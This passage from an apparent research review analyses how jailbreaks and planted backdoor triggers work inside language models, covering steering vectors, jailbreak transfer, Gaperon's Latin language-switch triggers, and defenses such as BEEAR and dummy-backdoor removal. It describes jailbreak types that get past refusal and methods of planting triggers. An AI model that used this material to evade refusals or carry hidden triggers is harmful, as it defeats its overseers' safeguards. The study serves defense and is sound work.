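Here all the vectors have length 1, and the private parts are perpendicular to g and to one another, so the cosine between any two vᵢ is c. With c = 0.5, half of each vᵢ's squared length lies along g. Subtracting any one of them would push the model about equally far along g, which would explain why the vectors were nearly interchangeable. The same arithmetic fits the refusal categories, since projecting out a single vᵢ still leaves half of a signal along g.

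The part the vectors share may reflect more than the mechanism of jailbreaking. Each vector captures the difference between a bare request and a longer, stranger prompt, so it also reflects how the model represents unusual instructions in general. The proper baseline would be vectors from wrappers that surround the same requests with odd text but fail to jailbreak the model. Ball and colleagues built vectors only for the jailbreak types that worked, but the types that failed could have supplied this baseline. The experiment with added vectors partly addresses this concern, because adding a vector that represented only a prompt's strangeness would be unlikely to make a model comply.

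The random control was also weak because, as the sycophancy experiment showed, random directions from the whole space are a weaker baseline than directions in which real activations vary. A random vector stopped between 29 and 43 percent of the jailbreaks, and some of these successes on Qwen were answers cut off after a few words. Still, the jailbreak vectors had a much larger effect, reducing the jailbreak success rate to nearly zero, compared with roughly 60 percent under a random vector. They mostly produced coherent refusals, with occasional repetition.

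The choice of jailbreaks also limits the result. The researchers left out jailbreaks that need several turns of conversation and requests in standard encodings such as base64. The model has to decode an encoded request, a step that a role-playing prompt doesn't need, so the study omitted some of the types most likely to work differently.

### Which jailbreaks carry over to other models

Some evidence on encoded requests comes from *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), a study of jailbreak transfer between models. The study tested 33 types of jailbreak on 313 harmful requests in 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each of the 10,329 prompts ten times, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. A jailbreak's strength on a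 model was its average score, and its success was its highest score.

They measured the similarity of two models without any harmful text. Each model processed the same 10,000 benign prompts, and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in that model. The similarity of two models is then the overlap of their lists:

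similarity = neighbor pairs found in both models / neighbor pairs found in either model

This works for models with activations of different sizes, and it doesn't change if one model's activation space is rotated relative to the other's.

A jailbreak was more likely to transfer from one model to another if it was stronger on the first model and if the two models were more alike. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

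To test whether similarity causes transfer, the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 benign instructions. They also trained it on its own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safety training. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from agreeing on about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbors to about 59, where chance would give one. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. The training also taught the imitator the other model's habits of answering, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of internal similarity.

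*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the later version of the study, compares types of jailbreak. Persona prompts transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise the text of the request, for example by deleting its vowels. The researchers suggest that persona prompts exploit the way models commonly represent natural language, whereas ciphers depend on quirks of the individual model. If so, the two kinds get a model to comply through different early steps. But a cipher may also fail on a second model because that model can't read it, and the judge gives a useless answer the same low score as a refusal.

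Jailbreaks may also share a mechanism within one model that other models do not share. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks acting directly on a language model's internal representations jailbroke the models they targeted but failed on others. The same change to the representations evidently does not have the same effect in another model, which is expected given that Oozeer and colleagues needed maps to move steering vectors between models.

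Individual jailbreaks can be fragile. For nearly one prompt in five, the judge's scores covered the full range from 0 to 1 across ten answers from the same model. Ball and colleagues took only one answer to each prompt, so their "successful" jailbreaks must have included some that barely worked, which may be why a random vector stopped so many. Many of these attacks are also outdated. In a February 2026 talk, Angell said that most models now detect and refuse simple attacks of this kind (Bau Lab, 2026).

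### Steering vectors that have nothing to do with jailbreaks

Steering vectors that were not derived from jailbreaks can still affect them. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They built each vector from pairs of multiple-choice answers that differed only in whether the chosen letter expressed the trait. Then they steered the models on 100 harmful requests. They presented the requests plainly and with two simple jailbreaks that Ball and colleagues had used, one that forbids refusing and one that dictates the opening of the answer.

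Depending on the trait, steering raised attack success by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. On plain requests, a self-awareness vector raised the success rate in Qwen 14B from 4 to 42 percent, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80 percent. A trait's meaning predicted its effect poorly. For example, steering a model toward coordinating with other AI systems made it harder to jailbreak.

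The angle to the refusal direction predicted a vector's effect much better. For the jailbreak that dictates the opening, Li and colleagues compared each vector's cosine with the refusal direction to its effect on attack success. In five of the six models, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95. Vectors that pointed against refusal made jailbreaks easier, and vectors that pointed along it made them harder. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no relationship.

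The team then removed the refusal component from each steering vector before using it:

v⊥ = v − (v · r̂) r̂

Removing the interference along this one direction typically shrank steering's effect on jailbreaks by only 15 to 25 percent, so the interference explains only part of the effect. In Qwen 14B, for instance, steering changed the success of the opening-line jailbreak by an average of 20.6 percentage points before the removal and 17.4 after it.

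Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may occupy several dimensions, as the cones suggest, so that v⊥ still overlaps with dimensions other than r̂. Or later layers may turn v⊥ back into a push along the refusal direction. Both would fit a correlation above 0.9 even though the component along r̂ accounts for only about a fifth of the effect, since a vector's cosine with r̂ could indicate how it acts on a larger refusal system.

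This makes the transfer between jailbreak types harder to interpret. If a vector for coordinating with other AI systems can prevent some jailbreaks, then a persona vector might prevent a suffix jailbreak even if persona prompts and suffixes have nothing specific in common. Both vectors may just overlap with refusal. A fair control for Ball and colleagues would be to subtract trait vectors of the same length and count how many jailbreaks still worked. The jailbreak vectors probably share more than an overlap with refusal, since they brought the success rate close to zero, but the two studies used different models and strengths, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

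### Differences before the decision to refuse

Every successful jailbreak ends in compliance, so the jailbreak vectors may share no more than the decision to comply. Ball and colleagues took the vectors from a middle layer, before the model had written anything, but activations halfway through a model can already partly predict whether a jailbreak will work. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that probes on Llama-2-7B predicted which jailbreaks would work on fine-tuned versions of the model, with around 75 percent accuracy or more from about the 15th of its 32 layers. What the jailbreak vectors share could therefore be little more than the refusal direction with its sign reversed.

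One way to find out would be to remove the refusal component from the jailbreak vectors, as Li and colleagues did with traits, then recompute the cosines and rerun the transfer test. If the vectors were still similar, that would suggest a shared mechanism upstream of refusal, provided the experimenter had removed the whole refusal cone and not just a single direction.

Existing evidence suggests that jailbreak types differ somewhat at earlier stages. Ball and colleagues plotted the change that each jailbreak made to the activations and found that prompts clustered by type, even for suffixes that differed between requests. In the Vicuna models, prompts with style rules lay close together, as did prompts with fictional settings. This is weak evidence about mechanism, because these differences may not affect refusal.

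Their measurements of harmfulness are more informative. They built a harmfulness direction from harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them, then measured how much each jailbreak lowered the cosine similarity between that direction and the activation at the end of the instruction. Most successful jailbreaks lowered it, but the size of the drop varied and did not correspond to the success rate. Poems and requests placed among innocent tasks tended to lower it most, yet the poems worked on only 33 percent of requests in Vicuna 13B. In Qwen, an amoral persona worked on 97 percent with a smaller drop. The drops were much smaller overall in MPT.

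Ball and colleagues suggest that some jailbreaks may succeed even though the model recognizes the harm, either because that recognition doesn't lead to a refusal or because the model's tendency to follow instructions overrides it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites supporting evidence from Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. Under some successful jailbreaks, the refusal signal disappeared while the model still registered the request as harmful.

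That finding also casts doubt on part of Ball and colleagues' measurement, because they took it at the end-of-instruction marker, where the refusal signal would be. They anticipated the problem and repeated the analysis with activations averaged over the whole instruction. The results were similar, but the drops in harmfulness were smaller in every model except MPT. So some of the apparent drop in the harmfulness signal may have been a drop in the refusal signal.

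Arditi and colleagues traced the early steps in more detail for one meaningless suffix in one small model. The attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the harmful request to the suffix, and the refusal signal fell. This could be specific to suffixes, since a persona prompt has no nonsense string at the end to draw attention away. Comparing a suffix with planted triggers requires a model that responds to both.

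Adversarial suffixes also have effects outside the refusal direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suffixes transferred better to new prompts and models when they pushed activations further away from refusal, and also when they caused larger shifts perpendicular to the refusal direction. Persona prompts may work through a separate route. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a link between a model's internal representations of character and jailbreaks that match a character it has learned. None of these studies traces several types of jailbreak through the same model from the first layers to the decision, so the evidence for separate early routes comes from comparing different experiments.

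If different jailbreaks share only the absence of refusal, that signal would be of limited use to a detector, because refusal is also absent on harmless prompts. The detector would need a second signal, such as the model's internal representation of the request as harmful. Combining the two could catch a persona prompt that leaves this representation intact, but would tend to miss a jailbreak that makes the model represent the request as harmless.

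## Triggers that switch a model's language

Planted triggers are easier to trace through a model than jailbreaks because the investigator can know exactly which words matter and what they cause. Three studies from 2026 traced such triggers in Gaperon, a family of English-French models from the French research institute Inria. The models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted two backdoors during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. The Latin trigger "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches the output from English to French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" switches it from English to German. For each trigger, the training data included 25,600 English texts that changed language right after it. In one, a sentence about software for analyzing "large volumes" continues after the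 trigger with "de données" (of data).

The models were trained on each of these texts only once, yet they learned the backdoors well. On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 91.2 percent of the time in the smallest model, 98.9 percent in the 8B model (8 billion parameters) and 99.3 percent in the largest. The German trigger was within two percentage points of the French one at every size.

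The backdoors are harmless by design, so the team could release the models for anyone to study. Kulumba and colleagues give two further reasons for working with a harmless backdoor. Training a model to misbehave after a trigger can also make it behave worse without the trigger, and harmful output is hard to score. A change of language is easy to score by comparing the scores (logits) that the model gives to possible next words:

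LD = average logit of French words − average logit of English words

This number changes smoothly, so it can register a component that contributes only a few percent of the effect.

### Heads that serve both triggers and ordinary text

Language models already have components that control which language they write. In a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, *Translation Heads* (2026) identified attention heads that encode the output language and a mostly separate set that encodes the meaning of the sentence. Steering about 1 percent of the heads of each kind made the model translate about as well as it did when given an explicit instruction. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* (2026) also separates a process that maintains the target language from one that represents meaning.

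*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines whether Gaperon's triggers use these existing heads. The researchers took 1,000 English passages and followed each with either a real trigger or a fake one, made of other Latin words with the same number of tokens. Using activation patching, they replaced one head's output under the fake trigger with its average output under the real one, and measured how much more likely the correct first word y of the French or German continuation became:

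effect of a head = log p(y, head replaced) − log p(y, nothing replaced)

The heads with the largest effects are the trigger heads. To find the ordinary language heads, the researchers repeated the procedure without triggers, using foreign-language passages in place of the real trigger and English ones in place of the fake. They kept the top ten heads from each search and measured the overlap by the Jaccard index:

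J = heads on both lists / heads on at least one list

For example, two lists of 20 heads that share 8 contain 32 different heads, so their index is 8/32, or 0.25. The index between a trigger and its own language ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes, which means three to six shared heads for lists of ten. In the 8B model, the French trigger shared five heads with ordinary French, and the German trigger shared six with ordinary German. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share only 0.1 heads on average.

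However, random lists are an easy baseline to beat. Both searches gave high scores to heads that make a French or German word more likely, so heads near the output could rank well in both, whatever happened in earlier layers. The three heads that stood out in both French searches in the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30, and the last layer is 31. Kulumba and colleagues found that each head that recognizes the trigger has only a small effect, so the ranking also tends to miss those heads. The overlap is therefore mostly evidence about the final stage.

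The French and German triggers also share three of their top ten heads in the smallest model, five in the 8B model and six in the largest. But ordinary languages overlap at least as much in the 8B model, where any two of French, German, Italian and Spanish share five to eight of their top ten language heads, even though Italian and Spanish had no planted triggers. The simplest explanation is that the model has general-purpose heads for choosing the output language, and each trigger uses them.

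A shared head still produces different output for different languages. The researchers took the head with the strongest overlap in each model and compared its average output after a trigger with that on ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. The similarity between the head's French and German outputs was much closer to zero. A detector fitted to the head's output under the French trigger might therefore miss the German trigger.

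The researchers also switched off the shared heads and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. This raised perplexity on German continuations more than switching off random heads did, both with the trigger and on ordinary German text. But perplexity on French hardly changed in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models learned so much French that they have other ways of producing it, in which case the French trigger uses the shared heads but does not depend on them.

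### A signal that a language probe misses

Kulumba and colleagues traced only the French trigger, in the 8B model, from the early attention heads that detect it to the last-layer MLP that turns its signal into French words.

The early heads are not very sensitive to word order. Four of the five reorderings of the three Latin words still worked about 96 percent of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70 percent of the time. But when the researchers shuffled the nine tokens in those words, the model preferred French on only 12 percent of prompts, compared with 98 percent for the intact trigger. The heads apparently assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together.

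From then on, nearly all of the signal passes through the last token. The researchers replaced the activation there with one from a prompt that had common English words in place of the trigger. This removed about 95 percent of the effect in each layer they tested, so the model has little or no backup route through other positions.

Attention in layer 17 contributed about 22 percent of the effect, more than any other component except the final MLP. That figure varied widely between prompts, and switching off the layer's attention did not reliably stop the trigger. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* also lists a head in layer 17 among those that the French and German triggers share.

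The most surprising result concerns the middle layers, where probes classified the triggered text as English. Kulumba and colleagues had trained a probe for each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. Such a probe computes

P(French) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w and b are learned numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the trigger adds a signal s to the activation, the result changes only through w · s. When s is at right angles to w, that product is zero and the probe gives the same answer as before.

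A toy model with two numbers per activation shows how the signal can still matter. Suppose the first number is −3 for English text and +3 for French text, while the second is normally 0 but becomes 5 after the trigger. Triggered English text then has the activation (−3, 5). The second number was 0 in all the probe's training examples, so the probe learned to use only the first and outputs "English". But a later layer can respond to the second number and raise the scores of French words. The real model has 4,096 dimensions, of which 4,095 are at right angles to any given w.

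The claim that the signal travels at right angles to the natural French direction is an inference from the probes. Kulumba and colleagues tried to check it by averaging the difference between French and English activations over their sentence pairs. But in layers 16 to 29, the differences varied too much in direction to give a stable average, so they could not reliably measure the angle. Their evidence that the signal is present in these layers comes from the overwriting experiment, which does not depend on the probes.

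The probe's output may also have a simpler explanation. In the probe's training sentences, the next word was always in the same language as the text so far. After the trigger, the text so far is English with a little Latin, but the next word will be French. A probe that had learned to identify the language of the text so far would correctly output "English".

Models can represent the language they are about to write separately from other information. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) copied activations from one translation prompt into another. Copying them at layers 12 to 16 of a 32-layer model changed the output to the first prompt's language but kept the second prompt's concept. Gaperon's trigger might produce this ordinary "write in French" signal. Running the probes on English prompts that ask for a French translation would help test this. If the probes also classified the middle-layer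 activations as English, the trigger's route to French would resemble that of an ordinary translation request.

### Features that detect and features that control

*LLM Forensics* breaks the signal down further, using sparse autoencoders trained on the 1B model (the smallest Gaperon) and the 8B model. The researchers looked for SAE features that were active at the end of a trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or random training text. Including translation requests helps to exclude features that just stand for French or German. They scored each feature by

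F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a feature's activations that occur on triggered prompts, and recall is the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

They then tested whether the features control the behavior. For removal, they set the selected features to zero on triggered prompts and counted how many still made the model switch language. For steering, they added a feature to prompts without a trigger and counted how many made the model switch. The table shows the best results for layer 15 of the 8B model, with autoencoders whose training data contained extra triggered examples. Results in the same row may come from different autoencoders.

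| Trigger | Where the features are | Best F1 | Prompts switched by steering | Fall in switching after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

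All three locations contained perfect detectors, but only features in the residual stream had much control over the behavior. This is because, in the circuit that Kulumba and colleagues traced, earlier layers have already written the trigger signal into the residual stream by layer 15. The attention and MLP outputs at that layer only add to the stream, so deleting a feature from either one leaves the accumulated signal in place.

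A feature can also control language switching without detecting the trigger well. In layer 26, no feature from the autoencoders trained without the extra triggered examples detected the German trigger with an F1 above 0.27, but removing features lowered the switching rate by up to 62 percentage points.

Other features only reflect a language switch that is already under way. At layer 31, the feature that best detected the French trigger was active on 95 percent of triggered prompts, but also on so much other text that its precision was 19 percent. It mostly promoted common French words. Removing it and two similar features did not reduce switching.

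In models without backdoors, a feature that detects a word may also have little effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely. In two Gemma models, few features did both strongly. Input features were concentrated in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third. One input feature was active on the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

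### Features shared by the French and German triggers

*LLM Forensics* reports that the two triggers share some features in the 8B model. In 13 of the 27 layers that qualified for comparison, at least one residual-stream feature detected both triggers with an F1 of 0.8 or more. The 1B model had no such feature in the 10 layers compared.

The sharing is especially clear in layer 15 of the 8B model. In each of the four residual-stream autoencoders from the experiment in the table, a single feature detected both triggers with an F1 of at least 0.998. But in the MLP output, the best detectors of the two triggers were always different features.

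A feature that is equally active after both triggers cannot by itself determine which language the model writes. The signal may therefore have two parts, one meaning roughly "a trigger is present" and another specifying the language. A detector for unknown triggers would need the first part. However, the comparison texts did not include fake Latin triggers, so the shared feature might respond to any odd Latin phrase. The autoencoders may also have merged similar phrases into one feature because they could use very few features at a time and about 1 percent of their training examples contained triggers.

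A two-part signal might also explain why steering failed for German. Removing the features found through the German trigger suppressed the trigger almost completely, but adding them to clean prompts never produced German. *LLM Forensics* attributes this to the small amount of German in the training data, less than 1 percent. Yet an autoencoder trained without any triggered text had a feature that switched 93 percent of clean prompts to German. A single direction can therefore make the model write German, but the features found through the trigger do not supply that direction. They may carry only the part of the signal that marks the trigger as present. Adding a similar feature could still produce French if, as *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* suggests, French is a default for these models.

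To imitate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger, the researchers trained some autoencoders without triggered text. At layer 15, these autoencoders still contained good detectors, with an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But the researchers identified those features among tens of thousands by using triggered prompts, which a real auditor would not have.

### Reused circuits or a separate route

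*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* concludes that triggers take over circuits the model already has, whereas Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the trigger's signal travels separately from the model's ordinary representation of French. The two conclusions are compatible because they mostly concern different layers. In the 8B model, the probes did not detect French in layers 17 to 26, and the heads that stood out for both the trigger and ordinary French were in layers 27 and 30.

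| Stage | What happens after the French trigger | Relation to ordinary French |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, layers 3 to 7 | Many heads combine the Latin words at the last position | Specific to the trigger, as far as anyone has tested |
| Middle layers | The signal stays at that position | Language probes miss it, but it may be an ordinary "write in French" signal |
| Output, mainly the last layer | Late heads and the final MLP produce French words | Largely the same components |

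The evidence for reuse is strongest at the output. Reuse is also least surprising there, because a model that writes French has to use whatever produces French words. A detector for signs of French would find them at the output, shortly before the model wrote the first French word. The same detector would miss the trigger in the middle layers, where a warning would be more useful.

It is less certain how much processing the two triggers share before the output. Kulumba and colleagues also tried to trace the German trigger, but the results were too noisy to interpret, so nobody knows whether the same early heads detect both. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found that training the 8B model to ignore either trigger also disabled the other, though the training may simply have taught the model to ignore any three rare words.

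All three circuit studies come from overlapping teams at Inria and cover one model family. The map of the three stages is based on one trigger in one model. *LLM Forensics* also reports an attempt on the 24B model, but the autoencoders for that model did not train reliably. It reports early tests on Apertus, another open model family with a planted German trigger, but the trigger did not work reliably. This may be because the training data contained only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice.

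Switching language is also an unusually easy behavior for a backdoor to produce. Gaperon routinely generates French, and safety training does not discourage it. A trigger that unlocks harmful answers also has to overcome refusal, and may need a different kind of signal in the middle layers. The French and German triggers also have the same form and origin, so any convergence between them may not extend to other backdoors.

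## Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Gaperon's two triggers have the same form, and neither has to overcome a refusal. Defenses against jailbreak backdoors have to handle a wider range of triggers, including words, styles and sentence structures. Some researchers have tried making the model misbehave in a way they control, training that misbehavior away, and checking whether the unknown trigger has stopped working too.

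### The claim of a uniform shift

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) made an early claim that triggers shift a model's activations in a "relatively uniform" way, whatever the trigger looks like and whatever behavior it produces. The abstract of the published version drops the word "relatively".

Their evidence was a set of plots from models with different backdoors. Some of the models were versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that responded to a Latin phrase or the word "SUDO" at the start or end of the prompt. Another Llama model got its backdoor from poisoned human feedback, and a Mistral model was a code-writing sleeper agent like Anthropic's. For each model, the researchers took activations from layer 9 of 32 for prompts with and without the trigger, then plotted them in two dimensions using principal component analysis. In every plot, the trigger shifted the activations in a consistent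 direction.

The plots show that one trigger affects many prompts in a similar way, but not that two triggers have similar effects, because the researchers plotted each backdoored model separately. Principal component analysis computes new axes for each model, so shifts that point the same way in two plots may correspond to unrelated directions.

The defense that Zeng and colleagues built on this observation is better evidence. BEEAR alternates between two steps. In the first, the researchers hold the weights fixed and search for a perturbation δ, which they add to the activations of the last five tokens in layer 9. It has to make the model start its answers to harmful requests with "Sure" instead of refusing, and the same δ has to work for every request:

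δ* = the δ that minimizes the average of [loss("Sure") − loss(refusal)]

In the second step, they hold δ fixed and train the weights until the model refuses despite it. They also train on ordinary prompts to keep the model useful. Neither step requires the trigger.

Zeng and colleagues tested the defense on eight models. With the trigger present, seven of them complied with between 83 and 99 percent of harmful requests before the defense and less than 10 percent afterwards. The sleeper agent wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 triggered tasks before the defense and on none afterwards. Layers 9 to 12 were generally the best places to add δ, a little later than the layers where Gaperon detects its Latin trigger.

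For comparison, the researchers searched for trigger text instead of an activation perturbation. Training against a 12-token suffix reduced the success rate of a trigger at the end of the prompt from 91 to 7 percent, but only from 90 to 79 percent when the same trigger was at the start. BEEAR brought both below 10 percent. By the middle layers, a single perturbation near the end of the prompt could evidently substitute for a trigger at either end.

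Perhaps δ imitates only the suppression of refusal, since the researchers search for that effect and many directions can produce it. For the sleeper agent, they had to search with examples of insecure code from the dataset that had created the backdoor. They also warn that the method may fail when the defender guesses the attacker's aim wrongly, for example by looking for jailbreaks when the backdoor inserts particular web addresses. This is hard to reconcile with a shift that is the same for every target behavior.

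### Comparing two backdoors in one model

A direct comparison of two triggers requires both in the same model. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues at the Japanese company NTT and Tohoku University trained such models, giving each a pair of jailbreak backdoors. They used three types of trigger with two examples of each:

| Type | One trigger | The other trigger |
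|---|---|---|
| Word | "BadMagic" | A random string of letters |
| Style | Biblical English | Shakespearean English |
| Syntax | A statement that opens with a subordinate clause | A question that opens with a word such as "how" or "when" |

For each trigger t, they computed a trigger-activated change (TAC), the average activation with the trigger minus the average without it:

TAC(t) = average over prompts x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

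This is a mean-difference direction built from matched pairs, so the content of the request largely cancels out. Ball and colleagues built their jailbreak vectors the same way. Iwahana and colleagues took the activation at the last token, averaged over 50 prompts, and used cosine similarity to compare the two triggers' changes at every layer.

In the lower layers, the similarity depended heavily on the pair of triggers. From the middle layers onward, it rose in many cases. Two triggers of the same type had cosines of 0.8 to 1.0, and pairs of different types, such as a word and a style, reached 0.6 to 0.8. One would expect this pattern if the model recognizes a strange word and an archaic style by different means and then produces a similar signal.

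These cosines are higher than the 0.4 to 0.6 that Ball and colleagues found between jailbreaks in models without backdoors. But even at a cosine of 0.7, about half of each change's squared length lies outside the other's direction. The experiment also had no baseline of rewordings that don't make the model comply. And each pair of backdoors came from one fine-tuning run with the same kind of harmful answers, which may explain some of the similarity.

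The changes may also share a simple effect, which is to move a harmful prompt's activations toward those of harmless prompts. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) compared harmful prompts with and without a trigger in backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. At first, their activations were similar to each other and far from those of harmless prompts. The trigger then moved the activations toward those of harmless prompts, until the model processed the harmful prompts as if they were benign. If every jailbreak trigger has this effect, the changes will point in similar directions, even if separate components cause them.

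### Planting a dummy and training it away

Iwahana and colleagues went on to test whether removal transfers. They call the defender's own backdoor a dummy backdoor. In the version for someone who has received a finished model, the defense works like this:

1. The defender takes 200 harmful requests, inserts the dummy trigger "BadMagic" into each, and fine-tunes the model to answer them. The training data also include harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't become harmful in general.
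2. The defender fine-tunes the model again on 200 requests containing "BadMagic", this time paired with refusals.

The defender never sees the attacker's trigger or training data, but must know what kind of behavior the attacker wanted. Both steps use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and together they take less than nine minutes on one GPU.

In the Llama-3.1-8B model with the random-string backdoor, the attacker's trigger worked on 83.84 percent of harmful requests before the defense, 80.81 percent after the first step, and 1.01 percent after the second. The table compares the attack success rate under this defense with the rates under two others. Plain refusal training means fine-tuning on refusals of harmful requests that contain no trigger.

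| Attacker's trigger | No defense | Plain refusal training | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 8.08% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 58.59% | 7.07% |
| Question syntax | 77.78% | 24.24% | 16.16% | 2.02% |

Each rate comes from a single training run and 99 test requests, so 1.01 percent is one request. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase, so useless or confused answers also counted. Neither limitation can explain the fall from 83 successes to one.

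BEEAR's figure for the random string is misleading, because the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. A model that refused almost everything would produce both numbers. BEEAR left helpfulness intact in the original study, so its poor results here may partly reflect a newer model and different settings. But it did much worse against the style trigger than against the word trigger, which is evidence against a shift that is uniform across trigger types.

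The dummy backdoor defense left the Llama models' helpfulness scores on MT-Bench about the same or slightly higher, but lowered Mistral-7B's from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. MT-Bench consists of ordinary questions, so these scores wouldn't reveal whether a model had started to refuse harmless requests containing strange words.

The result held in several variations. In one test, the researchers planted a dummy backdoor in a Llama model that also contained a word, a style and a syntax backdoor. Removing the dummy reduced the success rates of the other three from between 66 and 96 percent to at most 3 percent. The defense also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and on triggers split into parts and scattered through the prompt.

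Two further experiments tested backdoors unrelated to refusal. In one, the triggers made Mistral-7B begin its answers to harmless questions with "You are stupid", and removing the dummy reduced the other backdoor's success rate to between 0 and 3 percent. In the other, the triggers made models answer school mathematics problems incorrectly. With the attacker's trigger, Llama answered only 2 percent correctly before the removal and 70.5 percent after it, about the same as without a trigger. A general increase in caution can't explain the recovery in mathematics, so two backdoors for the same behavior can share a mechanism outside the safety system. However, both triggers in the mathematics experiment were odd words that the researchers had planted together, the conditions under which sharing is most likely.

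### Triggers that worked before anyone planted them

Plain refusal training is a weaker control than it looks, because the backdoored Llama models already refused at least 95 percent of harmful requests without a trigger, and training on more refusals gave them little to correct. The second step of the dummy defense trains the model to refuse requests that it currently answers, so it changes the weights more. Separating the effect of a shared mechanism from the effect of this difference would require a control that plants no backdoor and trains the model to refuse requests that it answers for some other reason.

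One set of results comes close to that experiment. The researchers also tried Biblical style and the subordinate-clause syntax as dummies, and they measured how well each dummy worked in the Llama models before they planted it:

| Added to the harmful request | Model with random-string backdoor | Model with Shakespeare backdoor | Model with question backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 2% | 3% |
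| "BadMagic" | 33% | 9% | 5% |
| Subordinate-clause syntax | 30% | 32% | 39% |
| Biblical style | 86% | 82% | 83% |

"BadMagic" worked on a third of requests in the model with the other word backdoor and had little effect in the other two models. So the attacker's word backdoor had partly generalized to a word nobody had planted. The same happened in Qwen2.5-7B, where "BadMagic" raised the success rate from 14 to 34 percent, and more weakly in Mistral.

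This kind of generalization seems to be common. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that substitute words also activated the backdoors it studied, and that moving the trigger elsewhere in the prompt made little difference. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that backdoor training inevitably creates alternative triggers, and show that patterns quite unlike the original can reliably activate the same backdoor. They also found that defenses aimed at the original trigger often leave the backdoor open to these alternatives. Testing a repaired model only with the attacker's exact string, as in the dummy experiments, could therefore make the removal look more complete than it is.

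The Biblical style, by contrast, worked on more than 80 percent of requests in all three Llama models, including the one whose planted trigger was a random string. The most likely reason is that the rewriting itself gets past the model's refusals. The researchers rewrote the requests with a small paraphrasing model, GPT-2, which may also have garbled some so badly that they were no longer harmful. Testing the style on the original Llama, without any backdoor, would show whether the planted backdoors contributed.

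In the random-string model, planting the Biblical dummy had no measurable effect, since the model answered 86 percent of harmful requests in Biblical style both before and after. Yet training the model to refuse requests in that style reduced the random string's success rate from 85 percent to zero. This suggests that the dummy doesn't need to be a backdoor. The important step may be training the model to refuse harmful requests that it currently answers, which is also how BEEAR works.

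Transfer from the Biblical style to the random string is still evidence of a shared mechanism. If an ordinary rewriting can serve as the dummy, that mechanism is probably part of how the model handles refusal in general, because the rewriting is connected to it without any backdoor training.

### Similar activations and similar answers

Two triggers may cause similar activation changes only because they lead to similar harmful answers. Iwahana and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways, using the two word triggers in a Llama model that had learned both backdoors together.

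They looked for requests on which the triggers produced different answers. They measured the similarity of the answers with a separate model that turns each text into a vector, and only 4 of 99 requests scored below the cutoff of 0.65. One of the four was for a script to create fake social media accounts. The model described such a script in prose when given the dummy trigger, and wrote something resembling program code when given the attacker's trigger. On these four requests, the cosine between the two activation changes stayed high in the middle and later layers.

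This rules out few other explanations, even apart from the number of examples. A prose description and a program are different texts, but both are attempts to comply with the request. The activations could be similar because both triggers had switched the model from refusing to complying.

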